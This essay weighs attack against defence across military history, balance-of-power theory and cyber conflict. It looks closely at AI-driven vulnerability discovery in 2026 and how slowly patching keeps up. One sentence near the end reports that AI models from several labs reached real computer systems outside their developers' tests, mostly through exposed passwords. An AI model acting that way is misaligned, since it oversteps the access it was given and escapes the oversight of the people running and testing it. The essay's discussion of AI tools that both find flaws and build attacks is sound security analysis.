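If $10,000 worth of drones threatened a $10 billion carrier, a navy would still come out ahead by spending $5 billion to save it. The carrier would survive, so a count of sunk ships would show no change, even though the navy had spent half a million times as much as its attacker.

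The navy's position gets worse if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose it costs the navy $50,000 to stop each $10,000 attack. Each interception is worth the money. But after 200,000 attacks the navy has spent $10 billion, the price of the carrier, and its enemy has spent $2 billion.

The argument holds only if there is an affordable answer and time to buy it. Oil buyers had both, since vegetable oil was already on sale. Nobody was trying to make vegetable oil stop working, either, whereas an enemy looks for a way around each countermeasure. In 1450 the English garrisons in Normandy would have paid a great deal for forts that could resist cannon, but nobody knew how to build one. A century later Siena knew how, but the expense bankrupted it. When a whole society is at stake, *V* is everything it has, so limiting the loss to *V* still allows it to lose everything.

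### What war deaths leave out

O'Keefe doubts that a worldwide death rate can measure the balance between attack and defense, which differs for each pair of opponents. Deaths also don't necessarily rise when attack gets easier. World War I was so deadly partly because defenders had the advantage.

Many other things affect the death rate. One of Tabarrok's readers suggests that better medicine has offset deadlier weapons, since many soldiers now recover from wounds and diseases that would once have killed them. The world's population also grew nearly twentyfold between 1400 and 2013, so a flat rate per head means nearly twenty times as many deaths. And the graph has a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 10 to 100 deaths per 100,000 people looks the same size as a rise from 1 to 10. O'Keefe thinks this makes the rate look steadier than it is, although he agrees with Tabarrok that the lack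 of a trend is interesting.

A society can end without a visible change in the global rate of war deaths. The invaders who conquered the Moriori in 1835 killed about 300 people, or roughly 0.03 for every 100,000 people then alive, which is too few to see on a graph of worldwide war deaths.

Territory, which O'Keefe prefers as a measure, does have a long-run trend. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control about 30 percent of the world's land. He is 99 percent confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1 percent, so much conquest must have succeeded in between. But territory is an imperfect measure too. Writing, roads and railways made large states easier to govern, whatever weapons they had. The number of states has also risen since 1945 as colonial empires broke up, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193.

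Ben Stewart, another of Tabarrok's readers, names several technologies that historians usually credit with shifting the balance between attackers and defenders. Castles favored defenders until cannon arrived, machine guns and barbed wire favored them again in World War I, and tanks then helped attackers. These shifts are relative, since conquering, as the political scientist Van Evera points out, is almost never easier than defending. He therefore calls a period "offense dominant" when conquest is merely easier than usual. Stewart still weakly agrees with Tabarrok's conclusion, because such a shift need not change how often states fight or how many people die.

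That is probably the best reading of the graph. In Europe, sieges favored attackers in 1450 and defenders in 1550, but the death rate stayed within its range throughout. The cost ratio can evidently change a lot without visibly affecting deaths per head.

O'Keefe also thinks the long run is the wrong period to study. A conqueror needs an advantage only for as long as it takes to win, and it doesn't help the losers if the conqueror's weapon stops working against other people a generation later. If the advantage is likely to be short, its owner has a reason to hurry, as some American officers argued in the 1940s. An average that is stable over six centuries can include many short periods in which one side could destroy another.

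### Are the worst wars getting worse?

O'Keefe originally also argued that the most destructive wars had become deadlier. No conflict on the graph before 1600 killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people, but several did in each century afterward. No war matched the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48 until the two world wars, about 300 years later. The choice of starting date matters, because the Mongol conquests of the 13th century, which came too early for the graph, may have killed a larger share of humanity than either world war.

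A commenter who had analyzed wars from 1816 to 2014 objected that the pattern could easily be chance. War deaths are heavy-tailed, which means that a few enormous wars account for most of the total, so one or two of them can look like a trend. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset measured how heavy the tail is, using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Among wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the share with more than *x* deaths is roughly

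(*x* / 7,000)^−0.53

By this formula, 30 percent of these wars kill more than 70,000 people, and about one in 40 kills more than 7 million. The formula also implies that the deadliest of 200 wars will typically be almost four times as deadly as the deadliest of 100. The record death toll would therefore tend to rise as more wars are fought, even if nothing about war has changed.

Clauset concluded that an unchanging process could have produced both the violence of 1914–45 and the relative peace since. That peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. O'Keefe later wrote that the commenter's objection and a longer post on the same subject had moved him significantly away from his argument about the worst wars.

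This retreat doesn't help Tabarrok much. If six centuries of data are too noisy to show whether the worst wars are getting worse, they are also too noisy to rule out that technology has changed the average. The average can also stay the same while frequent small wars give way to rare large ones. Each row below gives the same long-run death rate of 10 per 100,000 people a year.

| One war every | Share of humanity killed | Chance of no such war in 600 years |
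|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.1% | Almost zero |
| 100 years | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 years | 10% | 55% |
| 10,000 years | 100% | 94% |

Nuclear weapons may have moved the world down this table by making wars between great powers less frequent but potentially much worse. If so, the graph would show deaths falling until the next such war, and people would probably mistake the decline for good news.

### How often states have stopped a dominant power

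Political scientists have studied ancient history to find out how often one state ends up dominating its neighbors. They wanted to test the theory that when one state threatens to dominate a group of states, the other leading states will stop it, whether by forming an alliance, strengthening their own forces, or copying its weapons and institutions. Kenneth Waltz believed that this pattern held in every century. But scholars had based the theory on modern Europe, so more European evidence could not show that it was universal.

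Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, collected eight studies of different times and places. They count a system as dominated when one state has political and military control over most of it. A stricter rule would exclude even the Roman Empire, which had independent neighbors such as Parthia.

| System | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 900–600 BCE | Assyria dominated the region, then fell to the Babylonians and Medes |
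| Greek cities and Persia | 5th century BCE | A Greek alliance defeated Persia's invasion |
| Greek states and Rome | Around 200 BCE | Greek states called in Rome, which later ruled them |
| Northern India | 600–232 BCE | The Maurya Empire took over most of the subcontinent |
| China | Until 221 BCE | Qin conquered all its rivals |
| Roman Republic | 3rd to 1st centuries BCE | Rome conquered the Mediterranean |
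| The Americas | 1400–1800 | Aztecs and Incas built empires, which Spain then took |
| East Asia | 1300–1900 | China headed a mostly stable hierarchy |

*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) combines results from cases covering more than 2,000 years and finds no general tendency toward balance. States often tried to stop a rising power, but they repeatedly failed.

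Kaufman and colleagues offer several reasons why states may fail to unite against a conqueror. Stopping a conqueror benefits every state, including those that contribute nothing, so each has a reason to leave the fighting to others. The Greeks beat Persia in 479 BCE, but their victory monument lists only 31 of the many hundreds of Greek cities. A clever conqueror can make cooperation even harder by offering each member of an alliance a separate deal.

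States may also find it hard to tell which rival is the real danger. Around 200 BCE, Rhodes and Pergamon asked Rome for help against Macedon and the Seleucid Empire, which were closer and looked more threatening. Rome defeated both, and by 146 BCE it ruled Greece. Tlaxcala made much the same mistake when it allied with Cortés against the Aztecs.

Copying a powerful rival meets resistance at home, because the reforms that strengthen a state usually take privileges away from somebody. Charles VI of France refused to train his subjects as archers for this reason. Conquest can also make further conquest easier, if the empire governs well enough to draw taxes and soldiers from the land it takes.

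The same researchers also discuss what has kept some systems balanced. New powers can enter from outside, as Russia and the United States did when a single state threatened to dominate Europe. Strong local loyalties also make conquered people hard to govern. The dependence on outside powers is more worrying, because a system that covers the whole world has none.

Domination isn't the normal outcome either, according to the political scientist David Wilkinson. *Power Polarity in the Far Eastern World System 1025 BC-AD 1850* (Wilkinson 1999) classified the structure of the East Asian state system every 25 years. It found that different arrangements were each stable for a long time and that no single one was normal, whether several great powers, one leading state or a universal empire. *The Polarity Structure of the Central World System/Civilization, 1500-700 BC* (Wilkinson 2002) classified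 the system that grew out of Mesopotamia and Egypt every ten years, and found that the most common structures had either several great powers or one.

Waltz belonged to the realist school, which explains international politics mainly by the distribution of power. Some realists reply that the theory was never meant to apply everywhere. Jack Levy and William Thompson argued in 2010 that European states have often allied against a country whose army threatened to conquer the continent, but much less often against a leading sea power, which is usually more interested in trade than in its rivals' land.

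Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books on the balance of power and concluded that the strong form of the theory is untenable given the evidence. He thought a weaker form might be defensible. As he explains in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), this version would keep Waltz's account of the pressures on states but separate it from his predictions about the result. The revision is sensible, but it gives up the prediction people rely on when they say that rivals will catch up with a new technology.

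Realists still defend balance-of-power theory. Walt (2026), in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, says nobody should be surprised at how the world is reacting to Donald Trump's threats. Scholars disagree about whether there is still a dominant state to react to. Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks argued in 2023 that the United States was safely ahead of China and far ahead of everyone else. In a reply that the Cato Institute republished, Joshua Shifrinson argued that the same measures suggest the era of a single leading power is over.

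### Ten thousand years of weapons

There is much more data on whether states copy weapons than on the separate question of whether they keep their independence. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) studied 373 societies that occupied 35 regions between the Stone Age and the Industrial Revolution. They recorded which of 46 military technologies each society used, such as crossbows, chain mail or particular kinds of fortification, and combined these records into a score for each region in each century.

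They started from an older theory that larger populations contain more inventors, and that existing inventions make new ones possible. As an equation,

d*T*/d*t* = *kNT*

where *T* is the level of technology, *N* is the world's population and *k* is a constant. If either the population or the stock of technology doubles, technology improves twice as fast. Turchin and colleagues tested this alongside rival explanations by checking which conditions in one century predicted a region's score in the next.

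| Condition in the previous century | Effect on the region's score |
|---|---|
| Spread of iron and cavalry | 0.047 |
| World population | 0.039 |
| Advanced societies with related languages | 0.037 |
| Closeness to the Silk Roads | 0.027 |
| Farm productivity | 0.020 |
| Size or sophistication of the state | No consistent effect |

The effects are in standard deviations, so conditions measured in different units can be compared. They look small because most of a region's score carries over from the century before, but they add up over a thousand years. Even without counting that carry-over or the effect of related languages, the remaining conditions explain 72 percent of the variation. The result for farm productivity is the least reliable because it disappeared in some of the researchers' checks.

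Surprisingly, the size of a state made no difference, although Turchin and colleagues had expected large, well-organized states to invent and adopt more military technology. Contact with the network of trade and war that ran across Eurasia did matter, while being near other regions had little effect in itself. Arabia had no large states in about 300 CE, yet it adopted much of the same equipment as its neighbors once Roman and Persian trade drew it into the network. This doesn't contradict the history of gunpowder, where small states did badly, because a small state may have cannon and still lose to a neighbor that can afford ten times as many.

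Horses show how slow the process could be. Mounted warfare began on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas and spread south to farming societies over many centuries in the first millennia BCE and CE. Hard saddles, armor for horse and rider, and stirrups arrived at different times as mounted warfare spread, and heavy cavalry became a major part of armies across Eurasia and North Africa only around 550 CE. Societies in the horsemen's path responded with crossbows, better armor, stronger walls and their own horsemen. Mexico and Peru, both in the sample, had no cavalry until the Spaniards brought it.

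Over time, more and more regions came to use the same weapons. The first pairs of regions to share at least ten of the 46 technologies did so between 3000 and 2500 BCE, and others joined them century by century. But the data track regions rather than the societies living in them, so this convergence doesn't by itself show that societies returned to parity. If an empire conquers a region and brings its own weapons, the region's score rises just as it would if the original inhabitants had copied them. Turchin and colleagues say that future research will have to separate conquest from copying. Their data also come at intervals of 100 years, so the whole of the Musket Wars would fit between two observations.

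### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

A reader of Tabarrok's essay who posts as gwern points out that Tabarrok's graph could never have included a full-scale nuclear war. This problem is called observer selection, and it arises because people can only observe a past that allowed them to exist.

Imagine 100 worlds where the risk of a war that kills everybody is 1 percent a century, and another 100 where it is 20 percent. After six centuries, about 94 of the safer worlds and 26 of the more dangerous ones still have people. Historians in all 120 find that no war has ever killed everybody, even though the 26 more dangerous worlds were lucky to survive.

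Philosophers disagree about what these historians should conclude. One view is that survival is evidence of safety, since 78 percent of the surviving worlds are of the safer kind. Another is that people can't learn anything from surviving, because they could not have observed the alternative. On either view, checking the archives for past extinctions adds no evidence.

Observer selection hardly matters for most of Tabarrok's period. Nobody before 1945 had a weapon that could kill everyone, so it can't explain why the death rate was flat from 1400 to 1900. But for the same reason, we can't learn much about such weapons from those centuries. Only the years since 1945 are relevant, and gwern notes that fewer than ten states have been in a position to decide whether to build such weapons. They could have built bombs far larger than any in existence, or "salted" bombs, which spread long-lasting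 radioactive material over a wide area. He thinks they didn't because a sane government has no practical use for poisoning the planet, an explanation that depends on how governments behave rather than on the technology.

Near misses are better evidence. People survived the Cuban missile crisis and the Soviet false alarm of 1983, so those events are in the record whether the risk of nuclear war was low or the world was lucky.

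The history of conquest has a milder form of this problem. Conquered peoples often left few written records, so historians probably undercount the societies that a new weapon destroyed. But they can also easily miss failed attempts at conquest, which would bias the record in the opposite direction.

### When balance is worse than conquest

Even a reliable return to balance might not be good for the states involved. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe work out when two equal states would be better off fighting. Each state has resources worth 1 a year and spends *a* of this on arms. If there is peace, the states split some disputed issues worth *s*. If there is war, a state wins with probability *p* and gets a prize worth *w* a year, after costs, while the loser gets nothing. A state values next year at *d* times this year. Then

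value of peace = (1 − *a* + *s*/2) / (1 − *d*)

value of war = 1 − *a* + *p* × *w* / (1 − *d*)

Suppose *s* is 0.2, *w* is 1.25 and *d* is 0.9. If each state spends 10 percent of its resources on arms, peace is worth 10, and a state gains by attacking only if its chance of winning is above 73 percent. If each has to spend 40 percent, peace is worth 7, and a 52 percent chance of winning is enough. A state may therefore risk a war to escape a heavily armed peace.

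Arms spending is highest when neither attackers nor defenders have an advantage, because extra soldiers are then most likely to decide the war. If attack nearly always wins, attacking first matters most, and a few more soldiers make little difference. A strong attacker is also less likely to get stuck in a stalemate that leads to another attack.

Bressler and his coauthors find examples in Japan and China. For over a century after 1467, Japanese warlords fought constantly, but few could hold much territory. New weapons and better organization then made large conquests possible, and the Tokugawa peace followed. In China, better siege methods helped Qin end the Warring States period (475–221 BCE) by conquering the other states in nine years.

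By this reasoning, a countermeasure that removes only part of an attacker's advantage could leave both sides worse off than before. But the model measures each state's prospects before anyone knows who will win. The loser ends up with nothing and might well have preferred a long, expensive stalemate.

The paper urges caution, because leaders have often expected a quick victory and got years of slaughter instead. This happened to Japan in Korea in 1592 and in China in 1937, to Germany in the Soviet Union in 1941, and to Iraq in Iran in 1980. The paper also points out that states can end their rivalry by forming a federation, which brings the same savings as conquest without a war.

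## Have cyber attack and defense stayed in balance, and is AI changing that?

Computer attackers and defenders adapt to each other within months or years, so they have gone through more rounds of adaptation since the 1980s than gunners and fortress builders did in centuries. Software companies and governments have contained most new kinds of attack, though usually after much damage. In 2026, AI systems began finding software flaws much faster than people could fix them. Known attacks have also increased, but so far by less than known flaws.

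A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets an attacker do something the owner never allowed, such as read private files or take over the machine. A *patch* is an update that removes the flaw. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that attackers know about but the software's makers don't, so no patch exists yet.

### From the first worms to ransomware

In November 1988, graduate student Robert Morris released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It slowed or disabled thousands of machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. Within a couple of days, programmers had worked out how to stop it, and by the end of the month the US government had funded a permanent team to coordinate responses to such emergencies.

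Later worms spread much faster. In January 2003 the Slammer worm reached most of the computers vulnerable to it in about ten minutes. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but many owners had not installed it. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, recall in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that 15-year-olds could once bring down leading online shops and search engines. They think the balance between attackers and defenders was completely upset for a short time.

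Defenders recovered through unglamorous work. Microsoft paused new work on Windows in 2002 so that its programmers could look for flaws, and in 2003 it began releasing patches on a fixed day each month. In 2004 it turned on a firewall by default, which blocked the unsolicited connections that many worms relied on. Companies offered outsiders payments, called bug bounties, for reporting flaws. Programmers built automated testing tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge amounts of random or malformed input until it fails.

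Governments were meanwhile learning to use vulnerabilities as weapons. Stuxnet, an American and Israeli worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It used four zero-days in Windows, a very large number for one operation. Iran replaced the broken machines and continued enriching uranium.

Criminals found a simpler way to profit by encrypting a victim's files and demanding money for the key. WannaCry, which struck in May 2017, spread faster than any other ransomware has. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) estimates that it reached between 3 and 16 million computers but encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand, because somebody activated a kill switch in its code. English hospitals still had to cancel about 19,000 appointments. As with Slammer, a patch was available before the attack, and this one had been out for two months.

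Defenders have kept the internet usable, though at a rising cost. No state has fallen to a cyberattack, and worms on the scale of Slammer are now rare. But harm has not returned to its old level. Ransomware was a minor nuisance in 2010, and by 2023 its victims were paying more than $1 billion a year, according to the cryptocurrency analysis company Chainalysis.

### Skill, cost and secrecy

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Rebecca Slayton argues that attackers have no natural advantage online. Many officials believe they do, because a defender must protect everything and an attacker needs only one way in. Slayton compares what each side gains from an operation, minus what it spends, and argues that the costs depend mainly on people. An organization must be well run to manage complicated technology cheaply, whether it is attacking or defending.

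The costs also depend on how ambitious each side's goals are. Stealing a list of passwords takes much less preparation than breaking a centrifuge, which requires detailed knowledge of the machine and the plant around it. Slayton estimates that Stuxnet cost its makers much more than it cost Iran. She also thinks each government valued winning at about a hundred times its costs, so cost probably didn't determine what either government did. On her account, the balance in cyberspace varies with each pair of opponents and their aims, much as the ratio between Countryland and Nationplace depended on who attacked whom.

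Stuxnet is an unusual case to build a theory on. In a review for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, a reviewer of Slayton's article calls Stuxnet a likely outlier because few operations use anything like the same resources. But the reviewer agrees with Slayton that the talent and skill of security staff matter most. Slammer and WannaCry also support this, because both did most of their damage to organizations that had not installed an available patch.

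Secrecy makes these claims hard to check. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) notes that estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by up to a factor of a million. Researchers can't count spying that is never detected or attacks that a patch prevented. Even when an operation becomes public, its consequences can be disputed. An article in War on the Rocks advises skepticism toward both claims and denials that such operations provoke a backlash, because the things researchers can measure are often the wrong ones.

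### Why more searching can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into a conflict. In their simplest example, a country can afford to wall off only half its border, so an invader goes around the wall. If both countries double their spending, the equal increases help the defender, because the invader's extra soldiers now face a complete wall.

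They apply the same reasoning to software. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, with neither able to find more than *N*. If the two search independently, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

If a program has ten flaws and each side finds one, they have probably found different ones, and the attacker has an average of 0.9 zero-days, meaning flaws the defender hasn't found. If each side finds five, the average is 2.5. If each finds all ten, it is zero. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker until each has found half the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

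An attacker often needs only one flaw, so it is useful to know the chance of having at least one. If each side finds any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of everything else, that chance is

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))^10

The average number of zero-days is then 10*p*(1 − *p*), which matches Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula. But both their model and this version of it treat a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. The last column below shows what happens if defenders fix only nine in ten of the flaws they find.

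| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of zero-days | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least one usable flaw if defenders fix 90% of their finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 61% | 61% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 94% | 96% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 61% | 85% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9% | 68% |

When both sides find 90 percent of the flaws, the defender is no safer than when both find 10 percent. Almost all of the benefit comes when the defender has found nearly every flaw, and leaving even a small share unfixed removes most of it. Large programs are harder to protect. If a program has 1,000 flaws instead of ten and both sides find 99 percent, the attacker still has about ten zero-days. The defender would have to find 99.99 percent to push the chance of even one zero-day below 10 percent.

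Searching for flaws helps defenders more when they find the same ones attackers do. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers seldom rediscover the flaws defenders find, so searching for them does little for defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated tools to overlap more than human experts do, which would help the defender. Suppose there are ten flaws, and each side independently has a 50 percent chance of finding each one. The chance that the attacker has at least one zero-day is then 94 percent. It falls to 40 percent if the defender has a 90 percent chance of finding any flaw the attacker finds. There is already some overlap. According to the security company VulnCheck, the company Aisle found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, well before Anthropic reported it.

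The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. That assumption fits 2026 poorly, because AI writes a large share of new code, including throwaway programs whose flaws never reach any public list. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that defense would win decisively if defenders could find most flaws faster than programmers create them, but they call the short-term effect ambiguous. A scholar writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* expects AI to favor attackers in the short term and defenders in the long term.

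### The flood of flaws in 2026

Security organizations give each publicly reported vulnerability a number in a shared list, known as CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives two counts for 2026 up to mid-November, 100,222 and 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI-assisted searching. Some of it comes from GitHub and VulnCheck adding old flaws that the list had missed, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). Both counts are well above the total of about 66,000 that an international association of security response teams forecast in June for the whole year.

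Attackers use only about 1.4 percent of these flaws, and VulnCheck finds that this share has stayed about the same. Because the total is growing, a stable share means that attackers are using more flaws. VulnCheck added 1,363 to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities between January and mid-November 2026, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). It counted 884 in all of 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), so the 2026 count was already 54 percent higher.

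Most of this rise seems to be recent. VulnCheck found nearly 500 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, or about 80 a month. If it has counted the same way since, attackers began using about 190 a month over the next four and a half months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) quotes VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity as saying that AI was helping defenders more than attackers. He was describing the first half of the year, so his judgment may need revising.

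Google's narrower count shows a similar trend. It found an average of 18 newly exploited flaws a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Attacks on zero-days rose only from eight a month to 11, although there were 22 in August. Google suggests that most of the growth came from attackers turning published flaws into working attacks more quickly, possibly with AI tools that compare software before and after a patch.

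VulnCheck's figures show the same pattern. Of the flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, 29 percent were used on or before the day of publication (about 21 a month). In the first half of 2026, the share was 23 percent (about 20 a month). Garfinkel and Dafoe's model covers only flaws that defenders have not found. The number of those in use hardly changed in early 2026, and most of the year's growth in exploited flaws has come from flaws that defenders already knew about, which are treated as safe in the model.

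Defenders also have less and less time to patch flaws. Clubic reports that the median delay between a flaw's publication and its first known use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, and that it has fallen further since the summer. In one case, VulnCheck published 14 flaws in a device that controls supermarket refrigerators, and the first attempted attack came an hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the American vulnerability database. The manufacturer had stopped issuing patches for the device in March. French investigators have found the same type of controller among the equipment that saboteurs compromised when they attacked refrigeration at some 700 supermarkets.

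Big software companies have kept up better. Microsoft fixed 163 vulnerabilities in April, 621 in July and 1,415 in October, according to ID.nl's *Patch Tuesday oktober 2026* (2026). Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025’s annual total* (2026) gives 1,413 for October, compared with 1,273 for all of 2025. Microsoft credits AI for the volume. When the October patches came out, attackers were exploiting only one of the flaws.

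Customers then have to install all these patches. Large companies often test each update first, in case it interferes with their other software. Microsoft's September patches, for example, broke things and the company had to send out an emergency fix, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws* (2026). The usual advice is to start with the flaws that attackers are known to use. The US government keeps a list of these, and only 26 Microsoft flaws had appeared on it in 2026 by mid-October, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Most organizations can manage a list that short, but it helps them only if they install the patches before attackers reach them.

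### Glasswing's backlog

Project Glasswing gave software makers early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Anthropic also uses its models to search for vulnerabilities in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026) shows the results of this search up to November 2.

| Stage | Number of findings |
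|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Maintainers have patched about one in eight of the findings Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic says human review limits the whole process, and it has confirmed flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report. In May it had already said that a major challenge was that vulnerabilities are easy to find but difficult to fix, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026).

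Garrity is harsher in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counting only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. Cornelißen explains in *Glasswing* (2026) that the lower figure covers entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 includes every patch that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its post by advertising its own products. By either count, most of the reported flaws are still open.

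Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity also argues that the many duplicates show other people finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, but under that definition they are not evidence that outsiders or attackers are finding the same flaws.

Many of the reports are also of little use. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, assessed 34 that Anthropic had published or sent him. He rejected 19 because they weren't vulnerabilities, rated six as minor, and had not yet decided on the other nine. Each false alarm takes time that a maintainer could have spent on a real flaw. Anthropic sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that had asked for everything, so those projects have to check them instead of Anthropic's reviewers.

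A well-staffed team can do much better. Mozilla's engineers connected Mythos Preview to their existing testing system and fixed 271 flaws for a single release of the Firefox browser. Glasswing's commercial partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Many of these partners patch their own products privately, so the public ledger probably makes the project look less successful than it is. The contrast between Mozilla and the volunteer projects also fits Slayton's argument, since they had access to similar technology and differed mainly in staff and organization.

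### PHP and HAWK

In October 2026 defenders only narrowly stayed ahead of attackers. Researchers using OpenAI and Google models had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many site owners feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before they could patch their sites. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites.

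Five days after the release, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation. Some website owners had restricted access to their sites, which requires no patch but turns away some visitors. This would be a poor option for a hospital or a power company.

HAWK shows how much easier the defender's job is before a product is in use. HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. The AI model Mythos Preview and one researcher had found the attack in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according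 to PostQuantum.com. No one had to patch anything because HAWK had not been deployed. If the same discovery had come ten years later, companies might have had to replace signatures in millions of devices, and a hostile government that made it first could have kept it secret.

### Can defenders use AI as freely as attackers?

Kapoor and Narayanan think defenders can absorb AI as they absorbed earlier tools. For years, fuzzers have been able to search software for bugs on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. They became mostly defensive tools because software makers had the same access to them as attackers and knew their own systems better. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore doubt that language models call for extraordinary government restrictions. But they do not expect an easy transition, and they list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as at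 real risk.

The comparison with fuzzers is helpful but incomplete. A fuzzer mostly finds ways to make a program crash, and an expert still has to turn a crash into a working attack. Mythos Preview can both find the flaw and build the attack. Besides giving skilled attackers more flaws to work with, as earlier tools did, the new tools may let more people carry out skilled attacks.

Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), sees a more basic asymmetry. He argues that automated tools do best when they get a clear signal of success, and that an attacker's software gets one (reported in Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). If the attack fails, the attacker has usually lost little and can try again. Defenders often can't tell whether a measure has worked, and they have to apply it to systems that people are using.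 A bad patch or an overcautious firewall rule can shut down a business as thoroughly as an attacker would. Somebody therefore has to approve each step and take the blame if it goes wrong, which slows defenders down however fast their AI is.

Chismon's argument applies much better to organizations that run old software than to software makers. A software maker can test a patch on a copy of the program thousands of times before anyone installs it, and get nearly as clear a signal as an attacker does. Mozilla and Microsoft have worked roughly this way, and their results fit Kapoor and Narayanan's account. A hospital that runs old software on machines it can't switch off is in the position Chismon describes. If both accounts are right, AI will make new software safer while people who run old software fall further behind, at least until someone also automates testing and installing patches.

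The NCSC is trying to do that with a planned system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon admits nobody yet knows how to make such agents safe enough to act alone, and advises organizations to keep improving their security by traditional means in the meantime. Martin says that by late September, after months of record patching, nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks.

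Patching software would not stop every attack. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems outside their developers' tests. They usually got in by basic means, such as exposed passwords. Organizations have known for decades how to prevent this, but many still fail to do so.

### Which features of cyber conflict AI alters

Lohn's review is the most thorough attempt to assess these arguments one by one. He collected nine reasons from the existing literature why defenders might have an advantage and nine why attackers might, then added 48 general features of cyber conflict that other scholars had listed. He asked how each would change as AI improves, from its level at the time to one that breaks what people now regard as hard limits. He identified 44 likely effects but no overall winner, and he considers the individual judgments preliminary.

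Owning the network gives defenders several advantages. They decide how to build it, and they can watch everything that happens on it and put obstacles in an intruder's way. Most organizations use these advantages poorly because they have too few people to study the records their systems produce. AI could do much of that work. In a summary for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Lohn argues that defenders could then gain more from AI than attackers do, because every delay defenders impose gives them more time to notice the intruder. But the AI has to be reliable, and defenders have to keep up with the faster discovery of flaws.

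Attackers can choose the target and the moment, and AI does little to change that. Lohn also counts defenders' need to be reliable and their greater bureaucracy as advantages for attackers, which is close to Chismon's argument. Better models will not remove a company's approval process, although a long record of safe automated patches might persuade managers to shorten it.

AI could change many features of the digital world in ways that help either attackers or defenders, depending on what organizations do. It will make the digital world larger and more complicated, but it could also reduce the number of connections that defenders have to monitor. It could take over work from employees who fall for tricks, but AI components have their own vulnerabilities. A company that gives one AI system access to all its data and equipment creates a single target worth a great deal of effort to attack.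 If the company has also removed its manual controls, its staff won't be able to run the equipment by hand while they recover from an attack.

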